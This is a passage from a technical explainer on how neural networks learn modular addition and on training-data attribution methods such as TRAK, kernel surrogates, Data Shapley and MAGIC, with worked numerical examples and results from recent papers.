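Modulo p, the two differences are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. With p = 5, the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 3) have the same sum, so their similarity is (g(4) + g(4))². The pairs (2, 4) and (0, 3) have different sums, so their similarity is (g(4) + g(1))². If the values of g are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected similarity is 4 for pairs with the same sum and 2 for pairs with different sums. Training changes the kernel from favouring examples with the wrong answer to favouring those with the right one.

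The choice of the function g hardly matters. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random block-circulant matrix, and an ordinary kernel machine then learned modular addition from part of the table. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data when given the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes when given the ordinary inputs.

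Two-layer networks trained on modular addition learned the same kind of structure by themselves. Their first-layer product WᵀW also had circulant blocks, and its correlation with the square root of AGOP was 0.955. The counterexamples to the AGOP claim showed that a high correlation does not establish that AGOP caused the features, but here the striped circulant pattern is visible in both matrices.

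The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Mallinar and colleagues use this to prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes exactly the same function as the wave algorithm, even for inputs that do not represent whole numbers. The proof requires a separate, hand-picked matrix for each possible answer and training on every pair in the table, whereas the machine that grokked learned a single matrix and trained on only part of the table. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that this machine succeeds for a similar reason.

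For modular multiplication, the learned matrix showed no visible pattern until Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers, which made the stripes appear. Every number from 1 to 60 is a power of 2 modulo 61, and sorting the numbers by their exponents turns multiplication into addition. AGOP contained the structure before the reordering, but seeing it required this fact from group theory, and they warn that in other tasks nobody may know the equivalent fact.

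### The steps between features and answer

If every output weight in a network that has learned modular addition is shifted by one place, the network computes a + b + 1 instead. AGOP sums over all the outputs, so it doesn't change. The eNTK's second block still consists of functions of a + b and a − b. Both measurements describe what the network distinguishes between, but not how it uses those distinctions to produce an answer.

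Nanda and colleagues found those steps in the weights. The matrix that converts the feed-forward units' activations into scores for the 113 answers consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix by size left over. Along each direction, the activations are approximately a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b)/p) or sin(2πk(a + b)/p), which accounts for at least 93 per cent of their variation. The matrix then multiplies these waves by the matching waves in c and adds the products, as the algorithm requires.

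They also checked this description by intervening on the network. Replacing 433 of its 512 feed-forward units with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the activations made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else halved its loss. No one has tested Lin's eigenvectors in this way.

The phases also came from the weights. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, both input numbers pass through the same weights, so the phase of a unit's output wave should be twice that of its input wave, and it was. Among units with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. He and colleagues prove that this makes the unwanted terms cancel. Scrambling the output phases would make the answers wrong, even though the hidden units would still respond to the same waves.

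He and colleagues also explain how each unit ends up with a single frequency. A unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one that starts out largest and with the best-matched phases grows much faster than the others. A kernel in the infinite-width limit cannot explain this, because the random differences between units average out. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why training should produce waves at all. It notes that gradient descent need not find waves just because they can solve the task, and that an earlier theoretical analysis assumed them from the outset. It tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

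The evidence about timing also depends on knowing the finished algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that the wave algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before test accuracy jumped. They measured this by keeping or removing the five frequencies that the finished network used. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Computing Lin's overlaps requires knowing which waves to look for, and one of the measures Mallinar and colleagues use compares each AGOP with the final one. An observer could not have used any of these measures to predict that the network was about to generalise.

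A researcher who did not know the algorithm could still have made a good start with Lin's method. The leading eigenvectors of the transformer's layer kernels, plotted against a and b, would probably have looked periodic, and comparing layers would have suggested that the feed-forward block combines the two numbers. To recover the algorithm, the researcher would then have had to read the phases and output weights, and change the network to check the result.

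## Do explanations by training examples predict the effect of removing data?

Researchers can test an explanation based on training examples by changing the training data, just as they test an account of a network's mechanism by changing the network. If a kernel score attributes 2 units of a prediction to one example, retraining without that example should lower the prediction by about 2 units.

Even an exact division of a network's output among its training examples can fail to predict the effect of removing one, as the furry toy example showed. The failure is worse when training examples are duplicated. Suppose a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, starts at w = 0 and trains on two identical copies of the example x = 1 with target 4. Domingos's formula, which divides a trained network's output among its training examples, gives each copy a credit of 2. But training on either copy alone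 also brings the output to 4, so removing one has no effect.

### Ranking retrained models

Removing one example out of thousands usually changes a prediction too little to measure, so researchers remove large random groups. For example, they train many models, each on a different random half of the data. An attribution method gives each training example a score, and the sum of the scores in a model's half is used to predict that model's output. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many test inputs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK* (2023), and it has become the standard measure.

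Suppose a method assigns scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1 to training examples A, B, C and D. There are six ways to choose two of them to train on.

| training examples | sum of scores | output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.7 |
| A and D | 4 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.4 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.2 |

The predicted order is right except for two swaps of neighbours, so the rank correlation is 0.89. Rank correlation depends only on the order, so a method could score 1 and still get the size of every effect wrong.

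### Regression on compressed gradients

TRAK is the best-known attribution method built on the tangent kernel. It replaces a trained classifier with its linearisation around the final weights. The output it linearises is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The linearised model is a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, and its kernel is the eNTK at the end of training.

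The gradients are too large to store. For a language model with 110 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, they contain more than 5 trillion numbers. TRAK therefore compresses each gradient by random projection. Let r be a list of random signs, one for each parameter. For two gradients g and h, the product (r · g)(r · h) equals g · h on average, because the terms that pair different parameters have random signs and cancel. Averaging over k such lists shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√k. With 10,000 lists, the typical error in the cosine similarity of two unrelated gradients is about 0.01, however many parameters the network has. Projecting each of the language model's gradients to 4,096 numbers leaves about 200 million numbers to store.

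The next step is to solve the regression. Write φ(x) for the projected gradient at the query, φ_i for the one at training example i, and Φ for the table with one row for each training example. The example's score is

τ_i = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i × (1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct answer on example i. An example that the network already answers with near certainty gets a score close to zero.

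The inverse matrix accounts for redundancy. Suppose a hundred training examples have the projected gradient (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 1). The query's kernel similarity to every example is 1. ΦᵀΦ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so before the last factor is applied, each of the hundred scores only 0.01, while the single one scores 1. These scores are reasonable because removing one of a hundred interchangeable examples changes little. In one test, Park and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.499 when they solved the regression and only 0.056 when they used raw kernel similarity. A list of the training examples most similar to a query under the eNTK is therefore a poor guide to which ones mattered to the prediction.

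Finally, TRAK averages over several networks trained from different random starts, and sets small scores to zero on the assumption that most examples have no real effect on a given prediction. In 2023, TRAK used a handful of trained models to match the accuracy of methods that needed thousands.

Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to mT5, a language model that they fine-tuned on passages containing facts. A simple word-matching search was better than TRAK at finding passages that state a given fact. But when they retrained the model, leaving out the passages TRAK selected damaged its answers more than leaving out those found by word matching, or even those labelled as stating the fact. The text that best supports an answer may therefore differ from the text that caused the model to give it.

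### Surrogates that agree with the network

A test that takes less compute is to check whether a kernel machine gives the same outputs as the network. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed several kernels from trained networks and fitted a kernel machine with each one to the network's training data. Each kernel machine is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network.

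They used Kendall's τ to compare the surrogate's confidence in the correct class with the network's. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The trace NTK was the best kernel overall, with a τ between 0.70 and 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset. This kernel adds up the gradient similarities for all of the network's outputs and rescales the total so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. The table compares six kernels on CIFAR-10 and on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

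| kernel | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | BERT, grammar |
|---|---|---|
| trace NTK | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| trace NTK, randomly projected | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| trace NTK without rescaling | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| gradient of the summed outputs, projected | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| activations from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| activations from the last layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A τ of 0.78 means that the two models order 89 per cent of pairs the same way. The differences would not have shown up in test accuracy, since all six surrogates came within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy. Random projection reduced agreement only slightly, and it cut the calculation time from 389 hours to just over one for the ResNet and from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes for BERT.

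Engel and colleagues also trained a network on poisoned data, in which a tenth of the images had a yellow square and a false label. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. When they measured similarity with the trace NTK, this caught every poisoned image with almost no false alarms, while last-layer activations were useless. The kernel can trace an obvious shared cause, but they did not check the result by retraining without the poisoned images.

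For ordinary images, no small set of training examples dominated any of the attributions they examined. Each total came from very many small terms, which they think results from the rescaling. They conclude that showing only the few highest-scoring examples, as explanations by example usually do, can mislead.

Matching a network's outputs is weaker evidence for a surrogate than predicting the results of retraining, because the surrogate's kernel comes from a network trained on all the data. Deleting an example from the surrogate leaves the kernel unchanged, but retraining the network without that example would produce a different kernel. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, a kernel learned from one dataset could not match networks trained on larger ones, which suggests that this difference matters. Two kernels can also give the same outputs but attribute them differently to the training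 examples.

### Equal predictions, unequal values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a group's success among its members. Each member's share is the average improvement it makes on joining, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. Data Shapley applies this rule to training examples. With the two identical copies at the start of this section, the first to join raises the output by 4 and the second adds nothing, so each is worth 2. Sharing credit is therefore a defensible way to value an example, even though it does not predict the effect of removing that example alone.

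Calculating these values for a network would require training a separate model on each of a vast number of subsets. A 2024 method called FreeShap replaces each fine-tuned model with kernel regression, using the pretrained model's eNTK. In November 2026, Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, analysed what happens to the values when one approximates this kernel to save time. They prove that the largest error in any example's value is at most a constant times

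((1 + log N)/N) × ‖K − L‖,

where N is the number of training examples, K is the kernel matrix, L is its approximation and the bars measure the distance between them. A close approximation of the kernel therefore guarantees similar values.

Two models can make closely matching predictions but respond differently when training data is removed. Suppose the correct answer is 1, a model with no data predicts 0, and two kernels both predict 1 after training on examples A and B. The first kernel also predicts 1 after training on either example alone, while the second predicts 0.25 with only A and 0.75 with only B. Let an example's value be the amount it reduces the squared error, averaged over the two orders in which the examples can be added. With the first kernel, each example is worth 0.5. With the second, A reduces the error by 0.4375 when added first and by 0.0625 when added second, so A is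 worth 0.25 and B is worth 0.75.

This affects the Nyström method, a popular shortcut that reconstructs a kernel matrix from its entries for a sample of the training examples. Shin and colleagues construct cases where the shortcut almost always preserves the full model's predictions exactly but assigns badly wrong values to some examples. Keeping the kernel's leading eigenvectors was more reliable in their experiments with BERT, Llama-2 and a ResNet. On one BERT task, keeping one eigenvector for every 100 training examples made the calculation 22 times as fast. Training on the examples it selected gave an average accuracy within a percentage point of training on those selected by FreeShap.

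These results all compare one kernel with another. The reference values come from FreeShap rather than from repeated fine-tuning, so the guarantee applies to the network only when fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression. Malladi and colleagues found that it does not on some tasks. Shin and colleagues leave kernels that change during fine-tuning to future work.

### Random seeds and the best current predictions

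Retraining a network on the same data with a different random seed also changes its outputs, because the seed can change the starting weights and the order of the examples. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise by training 20 to 40 models on each of several hundred random halves of a dataset. For a typical test image from CIFAR-10, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

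If λ is this ratio and each output is averaged over R retrainings, noise lowers the measured correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10, even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per half and 0.77 with the usual five. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from two retrainings per half and correct the score for it.

Noise explains little of the shortfall on language models. Vary and colleagues tested EK-FAC, which weights gradient similarities by an approximation to the inverse curvature of the loss. EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2 with five retrainings per half. By the formula above, removing the noise would raise that score only to about 0.48.

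Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead fix the seed and predict how one particular model would have turned out if only the training data had been different. Their method works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. The calculation includes each step's effect on all later steps, which the path kernel leaves out. When the model is trained to convergence, the result for each of the two identical copies is zero, which correctly predicts that removing either one has no effect.

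When a random 1 per cent of the training data was removed, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those two, which aim to predict the average over random seeds. The result is still solid, since *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, reports a comparable score for MAGIC from fine-tuning GPT-2 400 times on different subsets.

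One method can now predict the effect of small removals almost perfectly, but it follows the whole training run instead of using the eNTK at the end. Each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the training procedure must be smooth enough that small changes in the data have proportionate effects. Ilyas and Engstrom's language results are for fine-tuning, which takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining.

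There is less evidence for most language-model attributions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes full retraining without the highest-scoring examples, but only for four test passages. Its main measure, the tail-patch score, is how much more likely a passage becomes after the finished model is trained a little more on those examples. The eNTK determines how much a single small step of this kind changes the output, so the measure favours gradient methods. It also tests the effect of adding data, which can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example with the two identical copies, a small extra step at the end has no effect, and neither does removing one copy, but removing both has a large effect.

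Different methods also pick out different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods based on gradients, internal activations and surface similarity of the text. Agreement between these families was low and depended on the task, but it was stable across models. Two methods can therefore be equally useful in practice and still rank the training data quite differently.

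### Effects that do not add up

MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent. Its scores describe the effect of small changes to the full dataset, and adding them up leaves out interactions between examples. The identical copies each have a score of zero, so their sum predicts no change, but removing both lowers the output from 4 to 0.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example where adding up individual scores cannot predict which training sets succeed. A model trains on some of four groups of data, and succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For instance, the task might be translation, with groups 1 and 2 both teaching English and groups 3 and 4 both teaching French. Training on groups 1 and 3 succeeds but training on groups 3 and 4 fails, so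 group 1 needs a higher score than group 4. But training on groups 2 and 4 succeeds and training on groups 1 and 2 fails, so group 4 also needs a higher score than group 1, which is a contradiction. The paper instead proposes a nonlinear model that predicts the outcome for a whole subset directly. This accounts for joint effects, but gives up the simplicity of one score per example.

Text collections contain a lot of repetition, so this is a practical problem for language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy and distracting material make attribution less accurate. Scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores helped, because averaging over a whole document dilutes the scores of the few words that matter.

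### Causes without a computation

Even perfect predictions about retraining would not show how a network computes its answers. For modular addition, they would show which training pairs a network needs to answer 2 + 4 correctly, but not that it works by adding angles. Engel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for surrogate models, saying there is "no guarantee" that a kernel machine reaches its outputs in the same way as the network it imitates.

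Defenders of attribution reply that it has a different purpose. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how much it improves decisions about pretraining data, and that its distinctive contribution is to explain why some data helped. Ranking examples by past influence is not enough, because the most influential ones may not be the best to show the model next. This defence is fair for many practical purposes. An engineer who learns that images with yellow squares caused a classifier's false answers knows which data to remove, even without knowing how the network detects the squares.
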